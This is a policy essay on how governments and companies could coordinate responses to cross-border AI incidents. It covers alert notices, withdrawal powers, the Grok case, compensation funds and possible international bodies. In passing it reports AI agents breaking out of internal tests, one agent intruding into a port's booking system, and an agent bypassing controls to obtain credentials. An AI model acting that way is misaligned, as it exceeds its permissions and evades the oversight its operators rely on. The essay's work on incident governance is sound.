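| Event | An AI agent entered a Dutch port's booking system without permission and cancelled at least 40 bookings. |
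| Timing | First known action: 12 March, 22:10 UTC. The developer found it on 13 March at 09:00 and told the US focal point at 21:00. |
| Origin | A Chilean freight company had asked the agent, built on an American model, to find cheaper shipping. No sign so far that a person or government ordered the intrusion. |
| Current state | The developer stopped the agent on 13 March at 10:15. It is checking for similar behaviour by other agents. |
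| Not yet known | Whether the agent copied data or changed other records; whether other ports are affected |
| Suggested action | Keep the system's records, restore the cancelled bookings and replace any passwords stored there. |
| Verification | A restricted annex gives the exact times of three cancellations and the account used. |
| Handling | Dutch authorities may share this page with the port and its customers. The annex is only for investigators and the people securing the system. This notice is not an admission of legal responsibility. |
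| Reply | Acknowledge by 04:30 UTC and call the duty officer on the number already on file. |
| Next update | 14 March, 14:30 UTC, or sooner if the agent's activity resumes |

The line for what is not yet known lets the sender raise an alert before the investigation is complete. If OpenAI's first email to Services Australia had listed access to credentials as an open question, the agency would have had a reason to replace any exposed credentials immediately.

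The notice went out five and a half hours after the US government heard about the event, within a 24-hour limit. If no one acknowledged it by 04:30, the American duty officer would call the next Dutch contact on the list.

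## Limiting the harm once several countries know

Suppose the Dutch duty officer acknowledges the American notice about the port at 04:10. Three governments now know about the cancelled bookings, but only the developer can switch off the agent, and in this invented case it already has. When a model runs on its developer's computers, the developer can usually limit harm fastest and in the most countries. Governments mostly act by pressuring the company or cutting off its users.

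| Who | What it can do | How far that reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Stop an agent, reverse an update, close accounts or switch off a feature in chosen countries | Everyone who uses the model through the developer's computers |
| Host state | Order the developer to act, or restrict exports | Possibly the whole world |
| Affected state | Block the service, investigate or fine the company | Its own territory, though some users will get round a block |
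| Cloud provider | Cut off a customer who runs a harmful model or agent on its machines | Its own data centres, in any country |
| Evaluation body | Check whether the fault is real and whether the fix works | Advice only |

The US export order of June 2026 took two Anthropic models offline everywhere, which no affected state could have done. But the US government acted for its own security. Kenya's health ministry could only have asked it to take a model offline over a dosing fault.

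Cloud providers can act only if they know who is using their machines and for what. Microsoft wants US law to require them to check who is accessing AI models, according to Giella's *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves* (2026).

### Why nobody can recall published weights

Taking down published weights does not stop people from using the copies they already have, as in the invented case of extortion in Brazil. These copies can run without contacting the developer, so the developer cannot switch them off remotely. Deleting the download page and asking other sites to do the same slows new downloads. But a recall would have to reach everyone who has the file, and the developer usually does not know who they are.

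Governments can still make the copies less useful to criminals. Cloud providers can refuse to run them for suspicious customers, and hospitals and power companies can fix the weaknesses that a model might exploit. *Microsoft's AI safety framework treats AI agents as insider risks* (Zorz, 2026) cites a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capability. After a closed model first shows a dangerous skill, defenders may have up to about that long to prepare before attackers have something similar on their own machines.

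Individual flaws leave much less time to respond. Zorz also describes a researcher who used an OpenAI agent to find a critical vulnerability in OpenJDK, a widely used programming platform, in about an hour. Roughly two hours later, the researcher had a working way to exploit it, for less than $200. However, Microsoft concedes that rushing out fixes has limited testing and led to outages.

### Which authority acts in Britain, the US and the EU

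Britain has no general law for taking a dangerous model off the market, so the response depends on the kind of harm. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act, which covers search services, pornography services and services where users share content. According to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. To get a site blocked, Ofcom has to ask a court, which can order internet providers to block it only to prevent significant harm to people in Britain. Other regulators would handle a case where an AI medical assistant gave a wrong dose.

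In the US, the Commerce Department can use export controls to restrict foreigners' access to a model, but the June order on testing gave no agency the power to withdraw an unsafe model from American users. State attorneys general can act under state law, as California's did in the Grok case.

The EU has the most direct power. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk in the EU, the Commission can also ask the developer to reduce that risk. The AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the company, and the Commission can make any commitments the company offers legally binding. The Act calls these measures requests, but the Commission can fine a company that ignores one.

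The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). The €15 million limit applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. For a company with turnover of €40 billion, the limit would be €1.2 billion.

The first test of these powers may come from the summer's breakouts by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, possibly within weeks. Stanciuc reported that the Commission said publicly it had only asked for information, so it had not formally accused either company of breaking the law. If it does open cases, withdrawal may help little, because a model that was never on sale cannot be taken off the market. Binding commitments on how the companies run their internal tests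 would address the problem more directly, provided the Act covers those tests.

A withdrawal order would also apply only to the EU market. The Kenyan clinics could keep using a model that the Commission had removed from European hospitals, unless the developer decided to withdraw it everywhere.

### What governments did about Grok

Many governments used these separate powers at once in response to the sexualised images that xAI's chatbot Grok produced in December 2025 and early 2026.

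| Date | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January 2026 | Britain | Ofcom contacted X about the images |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia | Both blocked Grok |
| 12 January | Britain | Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X |
| By 15 January | X | The company said it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people |
| 26 January | EU | The Commission opened an investigation |
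| 3 February | Britain | The data protection regulator began investigating X and xAI |
| Early February | France | Authorities raided X's Paris offices as part of a wider inquiry |
| 6 February | Britain | Creating such images, or asking for them, became unlawful |
| 14 October | Britain | Ofcom narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content |
| Early December | EU | A ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect |

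Other authorities used whatever powers they had. Just Security reports that India demanded compliance reports, Brazil's chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop the images, and California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter. US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores. Indonesia and Malaysia restored access within weeks, after the company promised safeguards.

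X and Just Security describe the changes to Grok differently. X told Ofcom (2026) that it had stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people, which sounds like a general change. According to Just Security, xAI blocked the images only where they are illegal. Both accounts can be right, because people could reach Grok in several ways and a company can restrict each one differently.

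British law did not cover all of them. In February Ofcom explained that it could investigate illegal images that users shared on X, but not the creation of such images by the standalone Grok service. The law generally does not cover images a chatbot creates in a private conversation without searching the internet. It does cover pornography created this way, but requires only age checks.

The harm was already large. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, estimates that users generated and spread at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images on X. That figure describes the scandal itself, not the number of images people made after the restrictions. Restricting Grok could not retrieve images that people had already saved.

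The legal cases have been far slower than the product change. By early December 2026 the Commission had not decided its case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and Ofcom's case was still open when it last reported in October. Ofcom had sent legally binding demands for information and, according to Digital Policy Alert, planned tests of X and Grok with its own accounts in February and March. It also found a problem that it said was not directly related to the reports about Grok, which was that some unverified accounts could still see pornography that X was supposed to hide from children. X fixed this.

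### Whether coordination failed

X announced restrictions on Grok within ten days of Ofcom's first contact and within three days of the start of its formal investigation. So many governments acted in those two weeks that the change can't be credited to any one of them, but together they got X to change the product without a treaty or a joint decision. This partly contradicts Just Security's argument that nobody effectively stopped Grok and that nobody could have without coordination between governments.

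Even at 1,000 images an hour, users would have made 240,000 in those ten days. A quicker joint demand might have prevented some of the images, although governments already knew about the problem and X could have acted without a demand.

The argument is stronger on where the change applied. A company that obeys each country separately gives the least protection to people in countries with weak laws or little commercial importance. Regulators can encourage this. In its January statement, carried in nen.press' *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*, Ofcom pointed out that platforms can protect people in Britain without changing what users elsewhere see. That approach respects other countries' right to make their own rules on speech, but it makes little sense for sexual images of real children, which almost every government wants to stop everywhere.

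Coordination would therefore have been most useful for agreeing on a single demand. If Britain, the EU, India and Brazil had all insisted on a worldwide block on images of children, xAI would have had less reason to maintain different versions. The four could still have left the rules on images of adults to each country.

The host state might have resisted even that. In September 2026 the US Justice Department backed X's attempt to overturn a €120 million EU fine (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The fine concerned X's blue checkmarks and other breaches, not Grok, but the case shows that an affected state may face opposition from both a company and the company's government when it enforces its law.

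Grok was also an easy case in practice. xAI alone controlled the model, the harmful images were publicly visible, and the company could restrict a feature without shutting down a service that hospitals or banks needed. National pressure would achieve much less against a model whose weights had been published or an agent whose developer was unknown.

### Why companies prepare too little for failure

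Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that this lack of joint preparation is a predictable result of companies' incentives. Frontier developers publish safety policies that set out which test results will make them add safeguards or hold back a model, and who decides. But these policies concern each company's own decisions and are mostly written on the assumption that prevention will work. They include little about what cloud providers, power companies and governments should do together if it fails.

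Even very good prevention fails sometimes. If safeguards stopped 99% of 200 dangerous events a year, two would still happen. Mengesha claims that some extra effort would now do more good if it went into the response. He does not conclude that companies should spend less on prevention, which he still considers the best investment against the very worst risks.

The main obstacle to preparation is that the developer pays for it while others get most of the benefit. Suppose a developer could keep a response team on standby for $10 million a year, and the team would reduce the expected harm from its models by $50 million. If the developer would have borne only $4 million of that harm, it would lose $6 million by hiring the team, even though society as a whole would gain $40 million. Each developer also has a reason to wait for its competitors to pay.

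Mengesha adds that vague plans help a company negotiate with regulators, because a published trigger limits its choices later. Triggers are also hard to set. If they are too sensitive, false alarms make people stop trusting them, and if they are not sensitive enough, harm builds up unnoticed. He cites experiments in which groups had to pay jointly to avoid a disaster. When the players did not know how much would be enough, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate.

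His remedies come from nuclear safety, public health and the protection of critical infrastructure:

- **Precommitment** means deciding before a crisis what evidence will make an organisation act and what it will do, and telling the others.
- **Shared protocols** give everyone compatible procedures and the same words for the same events, so that nobody has to negotiate definitions during an emergency.
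- **Standing venues** are groups that already meet, such as those in which US agencies bring together the owners and operators of each kind of infrastructure.

Mengesha would combine these in a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a list of possible emergencies, chosen by an independent panel. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and clashes, such as a cloud provider planning to cut off a model that an ambulance service planned to keep using. It could reward good plans with government contracts or access to public computing power. Companies might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

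The Grok case supports letting outsiders choose the scenarios. Under the Digital Services Act, X had to assess the risks of its own service. According to Vergnolle, none of its three annual reports assessed Grok, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X could not have left out a scenario that an independent panel required it to address.

Mengesha acknowledges that a company can file a convincing plan without the staff to carry it out. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. A registry would need inspections or exercises to expose this weakness. It would be least reliable for companies and states that refused to take part. Mengesha considers a global system unrealistic while governments distrust each other, so he suggests starting within countries or between pairs of allies, with procedures that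 others could join later.

### Practising the response

Mengesha's registry would include regular tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an invented emergency while organisers feed them new information. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, ran two on AI security incidents in 2024, one in June with federal agencies and companies and one in September on the financial sector. CISA used them to write a playbook on how companies and the agency should share information in an incident. The exercises dealt mainly with cooperation between companies and American officials, so they are only a partial guide to what two governments would need.

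An exercise between governments could begin with the notice about the Dutch port. Organisers would send it at night and record how long each side takes to acknowledge it, reach the developer and alert the port. They could then have Dutch investigators ask for logs that the developer's lawyers do not want to release. Later they could announce that a Dutch ambulance service relies on the same model, which would make a complete shutdown dangerous. They should include one forged message to see whether anybody calls back to check it. Every page should say that this is an exercise, since the Krško mix-up in 2008 showed how easily officials can confuse a drill with a real event.

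Such an exercise would be especially useful with China, which has prepared its own emergency plans. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China classes AI security incidents with natural and national disasters. A Chinese standards committee also issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services in September 2025. In a drill, American and Chinese officials could discover, with little harm done, that they assigned the same event to different categories or agencies.

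### Microsoft's proposals

In December 2026, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* proposed that countries prepare jointly for severe incidents. They would adopt compatible categories and common fields for reports, name national points of contact, set up secure channels for notification and response, and hold cross-border exercises. The channels would build on existing cooperation.

These proposals are sensible, and most resemble parts of the alert systems for nuclear accidents and epidemics. They would have helped with the nine days that OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal spent inside the Australian government, but not with the 83 days before it arrived.

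Microsoft's proposed reporting duty might not have shortened that delay much either. According to Zorz, the first notice would be due 72 hours after a company confirmed a critical incident. OpenAI said it waited to understand the facts, and it could have argued that it had not yet confirmed them. The duty would cover only the theft of a model's weights, escapes that affect national security, and failed safeguards that play a large part in serious harm to outsiders. The Medicare breach caused no known serious harm, so OpenAI might not have had to report it. Microsoft would leave near misses and warning signals to a separate system of protected sharing.

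Its ideas on control are stronger. Every agent would have an identity, an accountable owner and permissions limited to its task. Systems outside the model would enforce those limits, and high-consequence systems would also need an independent way to pause or stop them. These controls fit what went wrong in 2026. According to Canadian guidance cited by Zorz, a badly configured test environment was the main cause of seven of eight documented containment failures. An identity and a named owner would also help an affected state know whom to contact.

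Microsoft also wants legislators to decide in advance when a government may intervene. The measures would start with more information and testing, and could escalate to limits on computing power or stronger public control. Such laws would settle who has authority inside a country, but an affected state would still need the host state to use that authority on its behalf.

Microsoft has a commercial interest in these proposals. It sells cloud computing, AI models and agents, and it could afford compulsory customer checks more easily than a small cloud company. A narrow reporting duty would also spare it from reporting many lesser failures. Its record is mixed too, since it acknowledged that one of its agents had bypassed controls to obtain credentials and stored them outside the intended process. Still, some of the proposals, including compulsory government testing of the most advanced models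 before release, would restrict Microsoft as well as its rivals. Governments could adopt the contact points and exercises with little risk, but should set the reporting threshold themselves.

### Who pays the victims

Stopping a faulty model does not compensate the people it has already hurt. Suppose the parents of the child who died in Nairobi want to sue. The clinic is in Kenya, the developer is in California, and a third company may have supplied the software connecting the assistant to the patient records. The parents have to choose whom to sue, in which country and under whose law. If they win against the developer in Kenya, they may still need an American court to enforce the judgment.

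Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, explains why national liability law works poorly in such cases. A victim generally has to trace the harm to a particular person's carelessness or a particular defect. This is difficult with AI because a model's workings are hard to inspect, several companies may have shaped its behaviour, and those companies usually hold the evidence. Compensation standards and the capacity of courts also vary greatly between countries.

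Tran gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open model from the US. If the chatbot gives inaccurate advice, the local company's responsibility may be fairly clear, but the American developer's is unsettled. The victim's best claim may therefore be against the company with less money. Even a simple dispute can be difficult. An Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal, but the claim did not go ahead.

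Insurance can cover some of these losses. Insurers have begun to offer policies for chatbot errors. These policies suit cases with identifiable victims and measurable harm. They are less suited to a failure that hits banks and ambulance services in a dozen countries on the same day, because one event would produce thousands of claims at once. Governments have created special schemes for comparable risks.

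| Scheme | Who pays | What the victim must show | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear liability treaties | The plant's operator, usually through compulsory insurance; one treaty adds a fund from member states | That the accident caused the damage, not that the operator was careless | Many treaties cap the operator's liability, and many states have not joined |
| International oil pollution funds | The shipowner's insurer first, then a fund that companies receiving oil by sea pay into | That oil from a tanker caused the loss | A cap on the total for each spill |
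| COVAX scheme for Covid-19 vaccines | Donors, through a small charge for each dose | A serious injury linked to a vaccine from the programme | A lump sum, which ends any further claim |

The nuclear treaties would remove several of the Nairobi parents' problems. They generally send all claims to the courts of one country, and they direct those claims to the operator, so victims need not work out which supplier was at fault. The Convention on Supplementary Compensation also reserves half of its international fund for victims outside the country where the accident happened.

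An AI fund could combine these features. If frontier developers with combined annual revenue of $100 billion paid in 0.1% of it, the fund would receive $100 million a year, enough for 2,000 payments of $50,000. The parents would have to show that the assistant's advice probably caused the death, but not who made the mistake. The fund could pay them first and then recover the money from the company responsible, so developers would still have some reason to prevent harm.

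States would find it harder to agree on who should guarantee the fund in a disaster. Tran questions whether taxpayers should cover private companies' risks when AI, unlike vaccination, does not clearly provide a public good. Rival governments may also refuse to pay for harm caused by each other's models. Open-weight models would fit the fund especially badly, because a developer may earn nothing from the copy that caused the harm and may have no record of who ran it.

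## Choosing a lasting arrangement between states

A compensation fund would need somebody to collect the money every year, and an alert channel needs somebody to keep the contact list current and run the exercises. Governments could rely on agreements between pairs of states, give the Network a role in incidents, work through a coalition of willing states and companies, negotiate a United Nations framework, or set up an international agency with inspectors.

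Any of these arrangements would have to work quickly, get experts access to the model concerned and keep secrets. It should include both the US and China, the main host states. In the long run, it also matters whether governments are legally bound to keep their promises and whether the arrangement survives a change of government.

### Agreements between two states

Two governments can settle terms in months and fit them to how much they already trust each other. Britain and Canada could name Five Eyes channels in their partnership because both already used them. The only alert channel the US and China have agreed to build is also bilateral, since neither needed anyone else's consent.

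The weakness of bilateral agreements is the number required. The UN has 193 members, so if each of the others wanted an agreement with both the US and China, the two main host states, those two would have to negotiate 382 in total. They would probably start with allies and large markets, and Kenya could wait a long time. The agreements might also conflict. In the hypothetical case of the Dutch port, American, Dutch and Chilean officials could find that each pair of countries had defined "incident" differently.

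Few such agreements are legally binding, and they can end quickly. The US-China talks that began in Geneva in 2024 did not outlast the American administration that started them.

### The Network with a role in incidents

The Network's members have tested models together and know one another's staff. In March 2026 Chatham House, the London policy institute, recommended that governments consider expanding the Network's mandate to let it host rapid-response teams of technical experts. The teams would help diagnose a threat, contain it and coordinate the response, much as WHO brings doctors together in an outbreak. Chatham House thought it most feasible to begin with allied countries that already share intelligence.

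Such a team could have advised Australian officials in the Medicare case, though confidentiality agreements might have limited what British or American testers could say about unreleased models.

The Network would also need a permanent office. In 2024, *Safer together* compared three ways to provide one. A secretariat that rotates among members shares influence but loses experience at every handover. A secretariat based in one country is steadier, though other members may suspect the host of favouring its own interests. An organisation such as the OECD or the UN could offer legal immunity, wider reach and contributions in proportion to each country's economy, but it might respond slowly and give less attention to frontier risks. Britain's role as coordinator is closest to the second model, which suits incident work because a duty office should not move to another country every year.

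The Network has already survived one change of American government, but with a new name and a narrower purpose. Giving the Network a role in handling incidents would partly reverse that narrowing, and the US could block this change or decline to take part.

### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026, governments and companies signed a declaration, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), at a meeting in Paris hosted by President Emmanuel Macron. The signatories are the clearest example so far of a coalition that includes companies as full participants.

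The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has the fullest list of governments, with nine countries: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) has the same numbers. It lacks Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but includes the Japanese company Sakana AI. According to the Canadian page, the declaration was still open to new endorsements, which explains the extra countries on the Dutch list but not Sakana AI's absence from it.

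Neither the US nor China signed, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. The EU did not sign as a body, and only four of the Network's ten members signed. Google, Meta, xAI and all Chinese developers are also missing. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft made promises that their own government did not, which an agreement between states alone could not have achieved.

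#### What the signatories promised

The first of the three commitments is to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Signatories agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. If they do, a health ministry without a laboratory could compare results from several countries. According to the text, the Network can help make evaluation methods and results "more comparable and accessible" across regions, but the text gives it no role in handling incidents.

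In the second commitment, on responsibility, signatories promised to comply strictly with safety standards, but national authorities would set or recognise those standards, so the declaration creates no common limit on risk. Developers promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only in keeping with existing arrangements. Anthropic could therefore refuse Britain access to another model and argue that it had kept its promise.

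Developers made a firmer promise on shutdowns, committing to fail-safe mechanisms that can stop any model within their control, including during training and internal use. This covers internal tests like those in which the summer's breakouts occurred, whereas lawyers still dispute whether the EU's law does. Governments recognised a need for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. The Nairobi parents would face this difficulty in establishing responsibility.

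The third commitment concerns information sharing and early warning. The signatories call rapid alert systems "essential" but promise very little. They recognise the value of classifying incidents in the same way, sharing timely information about serious ones and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". Governments often use such wording when they cannot agree that a mechanism is needed. The declaration sets no deadline for issuing a warning, names no focal points and sets no end date for the exploration.

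Stanciuc reported that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth. That criticism is fair on incidents, because the declaration does not specify whom OpenAI should warn, or how soon, if another of its agents entered an Australian government website. Australia has also not signed it. The coalition could correct much of this by publishing a contact list and a 24-hour deadline for warnings, without waiting for the United States or China.

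### What the United Nations can offer

Kenya and most other affected states can join a coalition or a club of allies only by invitation. They already have seats at the UN, as do the US and China.

Three appeals in autumn 2026 raised the political pressure for a global agreement. On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which cited AI systems that had recently got round testing safeguards. The Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), counted 22 leaders from 20 countries. A day later the count was 21 countries and the European Commission, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The leaders called for mandatory testing of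 frontier models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body. Their appeal is not a UN document and is not binding.

The Security Council met to discuss AI on 23 September, at France's initiative. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises the invited speakers' proposals. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities, rapid systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for sharing threats. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and building systems for states to verify one another's claims. *UN Security Council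 hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio went further than either executive and called for licences for frontier AI.

The governments were much further apart than the experts. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, the French foreign minister urged countries to write common rules within the UN, while Michael Kratsios, speaking for the US, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause. Russia's representative wanted each state to set its own controls and wanted dialogue to proceed by consensus. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reported that the US rejected international controls on AI and China called for shared global governance.

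These positions matter because the US, China and Russia can each veto resolutions in the Security Council, which can bind every UN member. The General Assembly has no veto, but its resolutions on such matters are recommendations. A treaty would bind only the countries that joined it.

On 23 November Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His term ends in December 2026, so his successor will have to take up the effort. A year is too short to negotiate general rules for AI, but it could be enough for a short convention on notification. Such a convention would require states to name focal points and warn affected countries, without telling states how to regulate their companies.

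The UN could keep the list of contacts without sending sensitive notices to all its members. The host state could send the details only to affected countries.

Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 includes both the US and China and is far smaller than the UN, but most African countries would be represented there only through the African Union.

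### Chinese proposals and China's absence from the Network

Two reports for the World Internet Conference make a detailed case for a UN-centred system. Chinese institutions wrote most of both reports, with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge as a co-leader. The 2026 report states that it represents no country's position, so neither should be read as a Chinese negotiating offer.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, propose a platform with a mandate from the UN General Assembly, built around the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. It would coordinate policy, set standards and have some oversight power. States would take on binding duties gradually through conventions. Experts would discuss routine risks, specialist organisations would handle those in their fields, and ministers or national leaders would meet about the gravest.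 The report also recommends binding arbitration for disputes between governments, companies and the public. It notes that the Chinese government has proposed a separate World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

A year later, Qiao and colleagues focused on practical steps, suggesting specialist contact points across borders, agreed criteria for escalation and deadlines for response. Countries would start by exchanging methods and running joint evaluations, and only gradually explore mutual recognition. Verification would have three levels: checking a company's records against its promises, testing how its models behave, and running technical checks. The technical checks could include hardware that proves what computation it has performed and audits that do not expose confidential data. Different national systems could continue side by side.

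Much of this resembles what the Paris signatories and Microsoft want. The main disagreement is about who should take part. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh criticise rules made by "small cliques" and argue that bilateral deals and regional blocs have made international rules less open. That criticism has some force against the Network, which has no Chinese member even though its members publish warnings about Chinese models. If its American and British members found a dangerous fault in a Chinese model that Brazilian hospitals used, they would have no colleague in the group who could contact the Chinese government. China also loses, because its laboratories have no part in writing the testing methods that other countries may adopt.

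A UN-centred system also poses a difficulty for China. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), the Chatham House paper that proposed rapid-response teams, argues that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. An oversight body would then have little to oversee, unless the technical checks that Qiao and colleagues mention can provide enough evidence without such access.

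As a first step, the Network's members could invite Chinese laboratories to a joint test of an open-weight model before settling the question of membership. Such a test would not require any developer to reveal anything new. *Safer together* recommended similar contacts with an AI centre that China runs for the BRICS group of emerging economies.

### An agency with inspectors

People who want stronger oversight often compare AI to nuclear energy and propose a body like the IAEA. IAEA inspectors weigh samples of declared nuclear material, fit seals, install cameras and look for traces of undeclared work. They can do this because the material is scarce, hard to make and impossible to copy. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one weapon, so a shortfall of that size is cause for alarm.

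Model weights lack all those properties, since a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. The chips that train the models are easier to monitor. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a data centre with 100,000 of them would complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days. Inspectors would be unlikely to miss a site of that size, which draws more than 100 megawatts. With 5,000 chips, the same run would take about 19 months.

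| What a developer declares | How inspectors could check it | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips a site has | Count them and compare the site's electricity use | Chips at an undeclared site, or rented abroad |
| That a training run stayed under a limit | Examine usage records or proofs from the chips themselves | A run split among several sites |
| That a model passed a safety test | Repeat the test in a secure room on the developer's premises | A later version, or different behaviour in real use |
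| That nobody has taken the weights | Review security and access records | A copy that left no trace |
| What happened in an incident | Examine logs that the developer had to preserve | Events that nobody logged |

A fixed limit on computing power would catch fewer dangerous models each year, because better training methods achieve the same ability with fewer operations. Inspectors would do best at confirming declarations about large data centres and worst at finding a small team that fine-tunes an open-weight model.

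The nuclear precedent is least encouraging on who must accept inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, including the US and China, and exempts them from the full inspections that other members must accept. An AI agency with the same exemption could not require full inspections in the two countries that matter most for AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better legal model because its inspectors visit declared sites in all member states, including the US and China.

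Either kind of agency takes a long time to build. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953, governments approved its statute in October 1956, and it began work in July 1957. Its powers grew much more slowly. In 1991 inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities, but the agency's board did not approve a model agreement with wider rights to look for undeclared activity until 1997, more than 43 years after Eisenhower's speech. Negotiators spent over a decade on the chemical weapons treaty, which took effect in 1997.

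Chatham House accepted that a formal organisation for AI crises might become feasible later but thought that giving the Network a larger role was a better start. If the US and China ever agreed to limits on training, an agency to verify them could be worth the wait, but governments could not count on having one in time for an incident in 2027.

### Drafting the agreement before the crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that ordinary diplomacy can produce binding rules. In their view, the US has no incentive to accept international limits on an industry it can regulate at home, while countries that depend on American or Chinese technology care more about access to it. Better summits would not change those interests, but a severe AI crisis might, by making inaction worse for states than cooperation.

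Their precedents include Chernobyl, after which governments agreed on international nuclear safety norms, and the 2007–08 financial crisis, after which governments created the Financial Stability Board and stricter rules for banks. They also cite the 2017 WannaCry attack, in which malicious software locked computers around the world, because it led countries to strengthen their cyber authorities. They treat Covid-19 as a warning because the response was disjointed. They do not want a crisis, and they acknowledge that past crises often led to rules but did not reliably lead to good ones.

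Chatham House recommends that governments draft treaties and agreements now and keep them ready for an emergency. Governments should settle the main duties, the definitions and how the duties will be carried out in the draft. Other parts should be modular, so that officials can choose those that fit the crisis, and existing bodies should enforce the agreements where possible. Chatham House's example is an American-led draft on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of gases used in refrigeration, which was ready years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016.

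The nuclear notification convention fits the argument even better. In 1985, the year before Chernobyl, IAEA experts published voluntary guidelines on what to report. After the accident, states found the political will to agree on a convention, and they drew much of its content from the guidelines.

States can make some preparations without a treaty. Chatham House suggests that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI. The board's members include the US and China, so no new forum would be needed to plan for a faulty update that hits banks in a dozen countries. The UN's digital technology office could write a protocol for other cross-border incidents. Governments could also agree in advance on "red lines", such as evidence that someone is using AI to design a biological weapon, that would start the protocol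 automatically.

The history is more useful as advice than as a prediction, because Wilkinson and colleagues chose crises that changed something, and a longer list would include many that did not. A disaster could make cooperation harder if the US and China blamed each other for it, as they did over Covid-19. The events of 2026 suggest that smaller shocks can also prompt limited government action. The leaders who signed the September call cited recent misbehaviour by AI systems, and Australia planned a law after a breach that is not known to have exposed patient records. These responses created no binding international duty, but they produced text that negotiators can reuse.

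### The sceptics' case

Many governments will not let an outside body decide what their companies may build, and nobody can compel the US or China to accept one. Wilkinson and colleagues concede that the UN generally cannot override the will of sovereign states on technology. This is a strong objection to an inspection agency but a much weaker one to a notification duty, because a state that warns the Netherlands about a port's booking system keeps full control of its own AI policy. Even Russia's demand for national control would be compatible with such a duty.

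Free-riding is harder to prevent. States have the same reason as developers to let others pay for preparation that benefits everyone. Fixed contributions solve this problem among members. But countries can also gain by staying out of the arrangement, since a developer that dislikes inspection may move its data centres to a non-member country. To counter this, members must make access to their markets depend on compliance, which the EU could do far more easily than Sierra Leone.

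Sceptics also expect a body with many member states to move too slowly. Chatham House agrees that large consensus-based forums are likely to be too slow in an emergency, but values them for agreeing on common terms beforehand. The objection therefore applies much more to sending warnings than to writing the rules for them. If 193 governments had to approve each notice about a faulty AI medical assistant, the children in Nairobi would be in danger for weeks. They would be safer if those governments had agreed years earlier that the American focal point must call the Kenyan one within 24 hours.

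### The five arrangements side by side

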